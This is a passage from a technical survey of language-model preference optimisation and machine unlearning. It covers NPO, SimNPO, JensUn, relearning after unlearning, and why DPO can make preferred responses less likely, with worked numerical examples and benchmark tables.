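| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF scores highest on all three models, but only by small margins. SPACE leads SPIN by less than one point here, compared with nearly four in the SPACE paper. SPIN's gradient norm started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, as expected from a saturating loss, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. SPIF's scores levelled off after the third of six rounds.

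### Does stability need a contrast at all?

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* that pairing is a workaround for a flaw in the log-likelihood. A network computes a token's probability $\pi$ from a raw score, the logit. Training that raises or lowers $\log\pi$ changes the logit in proportion to $1-\pi$. This factor shrinks as $\pi$ rises but grows towards 1 as $\pi$ falls, so the logit keeps falling when training lowers $\log\pi$.

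DPO's fading weight counteracts this, but it can fail when two responses are almost identical, as in many maths datasets. Suppose the responses differ in one token, and the reference model gives both versions of that token equal probability. Once the trained model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, the margin is only 2.8 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight has fallen only from 50% to 43% of $\beta$. Since the correct token's probability can rise little further, nearly all further growth in the margin must come from lowering the wrong token's probability.

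The Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss changes the weight for each token instead. Above the token's reference probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the weight is still $1-\pi$. Below it, the weight is

$$\pi\,\frac{1-\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

which shrinks to zero with $\pi$. (BNF also divides by the length of the response.) If $\pi_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$, the weight is 0.8 at the start, 0.4 when the probability has halved and 0.08 when it has fallen to 0.02. Under plain gradient ascent it would have risen to 0.98.

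This works without pairs and without a coefficient like $\beta$. A rejected token's logit can still fall without limit, but it falls more and more slowly. The same weights apply to preferred responses, so a preferred token that has become rare gets a weaker upward push, whereas NCE would give it a stronger one.

Mao and colleagues compared BNF with DPO and with SimPO, a DPO variant that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the response's length. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard and accuracy on GSM8K.

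| Method | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 | 39.7 |

BNF preserved Llama's maths ability much better than DPO did, but DPO preserved Mistral's better. All these models were trained on general chat data, so the comparison doesn't test the near-identical maths pairs on which DPO is supposed to fail.

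Mao and colleagues tested BNF without pairs by randomly hiding one response from every pair. Llama trained this way scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 54.8 when trained on full pairs and 33.9 before training. Its GSM8K score rose to 80.1. Hiding a response also halves the data, so the lower Arena-Hard score may have little to do with the missing contrast.

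## Can a model be trained safely on negative samples alone?

Machine unlearning is the clearest test of this, because the training can use only negative samples. The goal is to make a trained model stop producing certain texts, such as private records or passages from a copyrighted book. Ideally, the result would match a model that never saw those texts. Retraining a large model from scratch without them is expensive, so developers fine-tune the existing model instead. The texts to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set.

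### Gradient ascent

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It raises the prediction loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Like any log-probability, this loss has no lower limit. If each token of a 100-token text has a probability of 1%, the text's log-probability is −461, and at 0.01% it is −921. The model would practically never write the text at either level, but the loss is still much lower at the second.

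The gradient doesn't fade either: the push on each token's logit, $1-\pi$, is 0.99 at the first level and 0.9999 at the second.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe a catastrophic collapse in language models trained to unlearn a set of texts, called the forget set. For a few steps, the model behaves more like one retrained without the forget set. Then its general abilities quickly drop to zero and it outputs gibberish. They attribute this to the gradient, which can keep moving the model by the same amount at every step after it has unlearned a text. Because the model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, these updates damage its other text too.

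### Dropping the preferred response from DPO

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each text in the forget set as a rejected response without a preferred partner. Deleting the preferred response's log-ratio from the DPO loss, and multiplying by $2/\beta$, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

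The reference model is the model before unlearning. Apart from the constant factor, this loss is the term for the rejected response in noise-contrastive estimation, so it is bounded below by zero but never reaches it.

The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each text,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start of training, the model equals its reference and the weight is 1, so NPO's first step is identical to gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the text becomes less likely under the model.

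| Log-ratio of the text (nats) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

With a small $\beta$, NPO is almost the same as gradient ascent. If $T$ is the log-ratio, then $\log(1+e^{\beta T})$ is close to $\log 2 + \beta T/2$ when $\beta T$ is small. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives $T$ plus a constant, and $T$ differs from the gradient-ascent loss only by another constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that the NPO loss (after subtracting the constants) and its gradient converge to those of gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero.

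NPO's loss is bounded below by zero for every positive $\beta$, but the smaller $\beta$ is, the further the loss can fall. It starts at $(2/\beta)\log 2$, so it can fall by at most 13.9 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by 139 when $\beta = 0.01$.

### Slower divergence

Like DPO's logistic loss, NPO slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. If training acts directly on the log-ratio of a single text, at a speed equal to the weight, gradient ascent takes 50 units of time to lower the log-ratio by 50 nats and 100 units to lower it by 100 nats. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ takes about 760 units for 50 nats and about 110,000 units for 100 nats.

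Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression with two classes. They measure how far training has moved the classifier's raw scores on the $n$ forget examples after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. Under gradient ascent, this distance stays between two constant multiples of

$$\frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so it grows linearly. Under NPO it grows like

$$\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1 + c\,\frac{\eta\, t}{n}\right)$$

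for some constant $c$, up to a constant factor. Both distances go to infinity.

The theorem assumes that the classifier has at least as many parameters as there are forget examples, and that the examples' inputs are nearly orthogonal. Unlearning one example then hardly affects the others. The theorem therefore covers the speed of divergence, but not how unlearning ruins a language model by damaging its other knowledge.

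### The TOFU experiments

Zhang and colleagues measured that damage on *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning. It contains 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, so a model retrained on only the remaining authors gives an exact standard of comparison.

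For each forget-set question, the benchmark divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, with both adjusted for length. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios with the retrained model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model that unlearns too aggressively also fails the test, because its ratios no longer resemble those of a model that never learned the facts.

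This test is more lenient for small forget sets. With 40 questions, the two cumulative distributions can differ by up to about 30 percentage points and still pass. With 300 questions, the most Zhang and colleagues used, the limit is about 11 points.

Each method was run on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs, about 125 steps for the 10% set. On the 1% set, gradient ascent reached its best p-value at the sixth step and then collapsed. On the larger sets, its p-value also rose and fell but never reached 0.05.

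| Share to forget | Methods other than NPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Some pass | Passes, with near-perfect p-values |
| 5% | All fail | Passes |
| 10% | All fail | Passes with good utility when combined with a retain loss |
| 20% and 30% | All fail | Passes with a retain loss |
| 50% | All fail | p ≈ 0.001 with a standard retain loss; passes with a retain weight of 5 |
| 90% | – | Passes with a retain weight of 12 |

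For shares above 10%, the test still used only questions from the original 10% set.

NPO's scores levelled off after several epochs. This makes it much easier to use than gradient ascent, whose best stopping point varied unpredictably. But the learning rate was falling after the first epoch, so the plateau doesn't show that NPO would stay stable in a longer run.

### What the retain loss adds

The retain loss is ordinary supervised training on the retain set, so NPO's best results don't come from negative samples alone. On the 10% set, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5. As the weight increased, general ability rose throughout, while forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 and then got worse. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the style of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model produces fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model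 would.

Adding the same retain loss to gradient ascent didn't prevent collapse. A simple example shows why. Suppose each nat by which a forgotten text becomes less likely raises the weighted retain loss by 0.1. Gradient ascent lowers the forget loss by 1 per nat, so the total loss falls without limit. NPO lowers the forget loss by only $W$ per nat, so the two losses balance and training stops when $W = 0.1$. This happens at a log-ratio of −29 with $\beta = 0.1$, and at −2.9 with $\beta = 1$.

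A retain loss can therefore give NPO the finite minimum it lacks on its own, but only if forgetting raises the loss on the retained text. If the network can separate the two texts completely, the forgotten text's probability can still fall towards zero.

Other bounded forget losses can also help. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) replaced gradient ascent with an inverted hinge loss, which largely preserved the model's general ability on TOFU.

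### Uneven weights and tuning

NPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so it doesn't account for how well the model originally knew a text. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that this puts too much training effort into texts the model barely remembered and too little into those it had memorised. They also point out that NPO's gradient weights are all close to 1 in the first steps, so they can't moderate those updates.

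Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. Apart from an optional offset, its loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text. Suppose the tokens of one answer have a typical probability of 0.9 and those of another have 0.2. NPO initially gives both answers a weight of 1. SimNPO with $\beta = 2.5$ gives them 0.87 and 0.035, before dividing by length. On TOFU's 5% set, SimNPO came closer to the retrained model than NPO did, and NPO did worst on the strongly memorised answers. SimNPO's loss is again bounded by zero without reaching it, so this changes where training pushes hardest but not the eventual drift.

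Two later methods try to reduce or remove the need for retain data. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong et al., 2026) notes that developers usually combine NPO with retain data, even though NPO was designed to work without it. The method replaces each token's reference probability with one minus the model's current probability for that token. With $\beta = 1$, a token's weight is then its current probability, so a token at 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one at 0.01.

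*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses only the forget set and weights each sample by its estimated contribution to what the model learned. The paper reports the same depth of unlearning as uniform gradient ascent, with 30% better utility on average. But the loss is still a sum of negated prediction losses, with weights that always sum to one, so it remains unbounded below and training has to stop in time.

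NPO and SimNPO also need careful tuning. A larger $\beta$ protects the model but can leave the targeted knowledge in place. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes targeted data more strongly than NPO, and *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) warns that NPO may act too weakly to remove unwanted knowledge.

Finding good settings can take a large search. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tuned NPO over values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 and three retain weights. A text's weight falls to 0.1 after its log-probability drops by 59 nats at $\beta = 0.05$, or by 2.9 nats at $\beta = 1$. To get a strong SimNPO baseline on TOFU's 10% set, *EvoMU* (2026) searched exhaustively over the learning rate, $\beta$, the retain loss and its weight, and the number of epochs.

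### Training towards a refusal

Another option is to give the model something to say instead. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train it to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. Their method, JensUn, compares the model's next-token distribution $P$ with the target $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

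This always lies between 0 and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A second term of the same kind keeps the model's predictions on retained answers close to the original ones.

JensUn turns a negative sample into a positive one by replacing the unwanted answer with a refusal. Ordinary supervised training on the refusal does this too, and its loss is also bounded below. The two methods differ in the size of their gradients at the start of training. If $q$ is the probability of the next token of the refusal, the total gradient on the logits is $2(1-q)$ for supervised training and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JensUn. When $q$ is close to 0, the first is close to 2 and the second is close to 0.

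| Probability of the refusal token | Supervised training | JensUn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The retain term has no gradient at the start, because the model still matches the original. Singh and colleagues argue that supervised training therefore changes the model a lot before the retain term can counteract it, and that later training doesn't undo the damage. JensUn makes smaller changes at first, but in principle it may barely change the model if the refusal is extremely unlikely.

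They tested the methods on 100 questions about little-known historical facts, such as details of the Cod Wars. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on all 15 rewordings, with and without unrelated examples in the prompt. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The win rate compares the trained model's general answers with those of the original model, so 0.50 means equal quality.

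| Method | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 2 | 46.8 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 50.4 | 0.10 |
| Supervised refusal | 1 | 51.3 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

SimNPO's answers became very repetitive here, despite its bounded loss. On RWKU, another benchmark, the model has to forget famous people. Models trained with NPO and SimNPO had win rates of 0.48 and 0.47 but still answered 50% and 43% of the forget-set questions. The model trained with JensUn answered 6% and had a win rate of 0.52.

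Training a model to give a fixed refusal could make it refuse questions it should still answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" gave that response even to commonsense questions. JensUn seems to mostly avoid this problem, since only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related retained questions were refusals or degenerate text. However, a retrained model would normally guess rather than say "No idea", so JensUn's target differs from the result TOFU measures.

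### Shallow forgetting and relearning

A model that no longer gives an answer may still recover it quickly. Singh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their unlearned models further. After fine-tuning on unrelated data, the model trained with supervised refusals answered 40% of the forget-set questions again, and the one trained with JensUn answered 3%. When they fine-tuned a JensUn model on the forgotten facts for two of the five historical topics, its accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

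Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) are much less optimistic in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. They compared 14 unlearning methods on TOFU's 10% set with three sizes of Llama 3. At the position in each answer where the model was least certain, they measured the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely alternative. This "answer margin" differs from DPO's margin, which compares two responses. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the answer margin ended higher than in a model retrained without the facts, so the unlearned model still favoured the correct token more than the retrained one did. The exception was a model whose general ability had collapsed.

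Their explanation resembles the example with a constant retain cost. Once a token is unlikely, a saturating loss such as NPO hardly pushes it down, while the retain loss still opposes the push. Training then settles at a shallow level of forgetting, and further epochs don't help. However, the forget gradients of four of the 14 methods don't vanish, and these methods mostly stopped above the retrained model too. For them, Yin and colleagues assume that the retain loss keeps the correct tokens likely, but don't derive this from the loss. So saturation is probably only part of the cause.

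They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 forget-set examples and asked it the remaining questions. The table shows results for three methods on the 1-billion-parameter model. The forget score combines four measures of how well the model still reproduces the answers, and ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the correct answer, so lower is better for both. The last column adds Yin and colleagues' correction.

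| Method | Forget score before relearning | ROUGE-L after relearning | ROUGE-L after relearning, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| JensUn | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Seven variants of NPO, including several meant to resist relearning, averaged 0.41, worse than plain NPO. Across all 14 methods, the models with the highest answer margins tended to recover the most.

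These figures don't directly refute JensUn's earlier results. JensUn's forget score of 0.71 suggests it had forgotten little in this setup even before the attack, so there was not much to relearn. The tests also use different data and score answers differently. Word overlap gives some credit for familiar phrasing, whereas Singh and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the fact was right. Still, JensUn's resistance to relearning doesn't automatically carry over to a new benchmark.

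The correction, called Margin Calibration, is a short extra round of training that lowers the answer margin until it is below the retrained model's. It reduced the average ROUGE-L after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, but it also reduced general ability on TOFU from 0.27 to 0.11. On the smallest model, the average answer margin fell to about 31 nats below the retrained model's, far past the target. The main version also needs a retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. A version without one resisted relearning almost as well but lowered general ability further, to 0.07.

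None of the 14 original methods passed TOFU's p-value test in these experiments, so NPO's success on Llama-2-7B-chat didn't carry over to this smaller model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to the middle of 2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that no family of gradient-based methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to a retrained one. They add that gradient ascent doesn't retrace the original training and leaves much of the model's internal representation of the data intact.

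NPO and SimNPO remain standard baselines, but newer methods often beat them. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (September 2026) reported that its method had higher average scores than both in all six direct comparisons, though the method's ranking against other kinds of methods changed with the random seed.

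## Why can preferred responses become less likely while a bounded loss improves?

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which grows whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the preferred one. Both responses can therefore become less likely while the loss improves. Since probabilities add up to one, the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The paper calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In mathematics, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement is harmful.

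### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can answer a question with No, Never or Yes, and initially gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Annotators prefer No to Never. The model gives each answer a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each score is the answer's own constant plus a term that depends on a shared number $h$, which roughly measures how affirmative the answer should be. This term is $-h$ for No, $-2h$ for Never and $+h$ for Yes. Training can change only $h$, which starts at zero.

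The score of No minus the score of Never grows by $h$, so $h$ is also the margin, which DPO increases. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

| Margin (nats) | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes (not shown) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.023 | 0.47 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.87 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.554 |

Training makes "Never" less likely than "No" by making the model more affirmative, which raises the probability of "Yes" the most. The loss saturates too late to prevent this, since the gradient weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43 at a margin of 3 nats.

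Now suppose the model has a separate score for each answer. DPO then raises the score of No, lowers the score of Never by the same amount and leaves the score of Yes unchanged. At a margin of 2 nats, the probabilities are 0.94 for No, 0.016 for Never and 0.043 for Yes. The loss is 0.598, the same as in the table, although this model nearly always answers No and the model in the table usually answers Yes.

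A lower bound on the loss therefore does not set a lower bound on the preferred response's probability, even if the loss can reach its minimum. For example, IPO with a target margin of 2 nats would give both models a loss of zero.

### One equation for two probabilities

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the loss placing only one constraint on two unknown probabilities. In the paper's example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, $\beta$ is 1, and the preferred response is labeled as winning 10 times out of 11. The loss is then lowest whenever the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this condition, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which would make the ratio 5.) At this ratio, the two probabilities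 can't rise beyond 0.952 and 0.048, where they add up to one, but they can both keep falling toward zero. The degenerate optima that Fisch and colleagues describe are an extreme case of this.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove a related result about what DPO optimises. They show that DPO's loss also follows if the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset instead of all possible ones. Under that weaker penalty, probability given to unseen responses costs nothing. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any unseen response, and no response in the dataset has a higher one, the best model gives each response in the dataset a log-ratio of

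$$\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta} - 1.$$

Every response in the dataset, preferred or not, therefore has at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward 0.5 below the best unseen one, a response becomes about 400 times less likely than under the reference model. The assumption about $r_{\max}$ is plausible, because a dataset usually contains only two of the countless possible responses to a prompt. But the result only shows that DPO's loss doesn't rule out such a model, and training may still produce a different one.

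*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a stronger claim from earlier work, that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. The claim rests on the fact that the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is never positive. However, preferred responses are a selection from those responses, so their average log-ratio can still be positive. Suppose the reference model generated both responses in every pair, and let $M$ be the average margin and $K$ this KL divergence. The average log-ratio of the preferred responses is then $M/2 - K$. They become less likely on average only if $K$ is larger than $M/2$, meaning that the model has moved far from the reference model relative to the margin it achieved.

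### Pushing down unlikely responses

An underdetermined loss allows displacement but doesn't explain why training chooses it. One proposed cause is a difference in gradient size. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and find

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}.$$

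If the preferred response has probability $\pi_w = 0.1$ and the rejected one has $\pi_l = 0.001$, the gradient on $\pi_l$ is 100 times larger than the gradient on $\pi_w$. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero with $\beta$ below 1, the gradient on $\pi_l$ goes to infinity and the gradient on $\pi_w$ vanishes. Yan and colleagues derive three properties from this: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into only suppressing rejected responses, and probability spreads to unseen responses.

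The formula is correct, but it treats probabilities as the quantities that training adjusts. Training a network adjusts scores, and a small change in a response's score changes its probability roughly in proportion to that probability, which cancels the division by $\pi_l$. For responses with separate scores, the DPO gradient is equal and opposite on the two scores, however unlikely the rejected response is, and it shrinks as the margin grows. The gradient ratio therefore can't cause displacement by itself. Yan and colleagues add that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, and their explanation of why the preferred response falls too depends mostly on this overlap.

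Their toy experiment shows the whole sequence. They trained a small three-layer network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses first became more likely and then less likely, while the unseen ones gained probability. A starting probability of 0.12 represented responses the model had written itself, and 0.02 represented responses from elsewhere. The problem was mildest when both preferred and rejected responses started at 0.12.

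In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) propose another mechanism, the squeezing effect, to explain why long DPO training on other models' responses makes even the desired responses less likely. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability mainly to the most likely response, rather than evenly to all the others.

Suppose four responses have separate scores. Gradient ascent on D's loss lowers D's score in proportion to $1-\pi_D$ and raises every other response's score in proportion to that response's probability. The table shows one large step, first with only the downward push on D, then with DPO's upward push on B as well.

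| Response | Before | D pushed down | D pushed down and B pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| B (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In the middle column, D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, yet A's rose by 0.10, with most of that coming from B and C. If D had started at 0.70, the same push would have made all the other responses more likely.

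The last column shows that squeezing alone doesn't explain displacement, because the upward push there more than offsets the squeezing. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never becomes less likely when each response is a single token and the network's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as two names for the same thing, but this proof shows that squeezing can occur without displacement.

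Squeezing probably matters more in long responses. After the first token that differs, the two responses continue in different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes no longer act on the same next-token distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses the model would almost never produce, because DPO often doesn't reduce their gradient enough. This is plausible because DPO's weight depends only on the change from the reference model, so a response that was very unlikely from the start still begins with full weight.

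This would also help to explain why DPO often works better on the model's own responses, since those tend not to be extremely unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes this argument and also tests a remedy for responses from elsewhere, which is to make the rejected ones more likely before DPO begins. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO.

### Overlapping gradients

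What the three-response example has, and the four-response one lacks, is a shared parameter. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out its effect in general. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to all of the network's parameters. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

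$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is positive and contains the step size and DPO's weight. Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, so the margin never shrinks. But each response's own change depends on the inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$, which measures how much the two gradients overlap. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

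| Inner product | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than ‖g_w‖² only | Falls | Falls more |
| Larger than ‖g_l‖² only | Rises more | Rises |

The bottom row is a risk for safety training, because an unsafe rejected response can become more likely while the loss improves.

In the three-response example, the only parameter is $h$. At the start, the gradient is −0.1 for No and −1.1 for Never. Their inner product is 0.11, which lies between their squared lengths of 0.01 and 1.21, so both answers become less likely. The gradient for No is small partly because No is already likely and has little room to rise. Yuan and colleagues report that in practice the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall.

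Text shared by the two responses makes the overlap larger. Suppose the preferred response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", but the contexts are so similar that the model makes both changes largely to the same parameters. Assume that it can't separate the two changes at all, that each position has only two possible tokens, and that each shared token has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.8 in the rejected one. If "Positive" and "Negative" are equally likely, a small step that raises the log-probability of "Positive" by 1 unit lowers that of each later shared token in the preferred response by 0.02 units. With more than 50 such tokens, the preferred response as a whole becomes less likely.

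Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were just "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. When both responses also had "sentiment" after the label, the preferred one became less likely, and a longer shared ending made it fall further. As predicted, the two responses' gradients opposed each other at the label and overlapped at the identical tokens. In a test on summaries with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses.

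### Similar hidden representations

A preferred response can become less likely even when it is a single token. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers. They then trained each model with DPO, on one prompt at a time, to prefer one single-word answer to another. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability at any point in 100 steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

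| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", and "No" |

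Training a model to prefer Yes to No mostly moved probability to other ways of writing "yes", which is harmless. When the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, the opposite answer often became more likely. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped the initial fine-tuning and when they used IPO.

Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every token has a fixed-length vector. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points the same way. In the three-response example, $h$ is the hidden state, and the vectors for No, Never and Yes are the single numbers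 −1, −2 and 1. Subtracting the vector for Never from the vector for No gives $-1 - (-2) = 1$, which is the vector for Yes.

Yuan and colleagues' theory of single-token responses holds the hidden state fixed, so it excludes this effect. Their experiment differs from the one on Yes and No in several other ways, including the model and the number of prompts, so the opposite results don't contradict each other.

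For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement from a pair's hidden states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states over all positions in the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for that fall, but it uses hidden states instead of gradients, so it takes much less compute. It is an approximation because each pair of positions has its own coefficient, and the score replaces them all with 1. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, about 69% of those coefficients were positive.

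To test the score, they ran DPO separately on five groups of 512 pairs, each from a different level of similarity. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. Preferred responses became much less likely in the high-scoring groups and more likely in the low-scoring ones. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement, even though small edits can cause it in controlled examples like the sentiment labels.

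The CHES score depends partly on response length. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a 50-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one would have a score of $5{,}000 - 2{,}500 = 2{,}500$. With the lengths swapped, the score would be $5{,}000 - 10{,}000 = -5{,}000$. Real hidden states mostly point in similar directions, and high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data with a version that divides each sum of hidden states by the response's length.

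### Training on refusals

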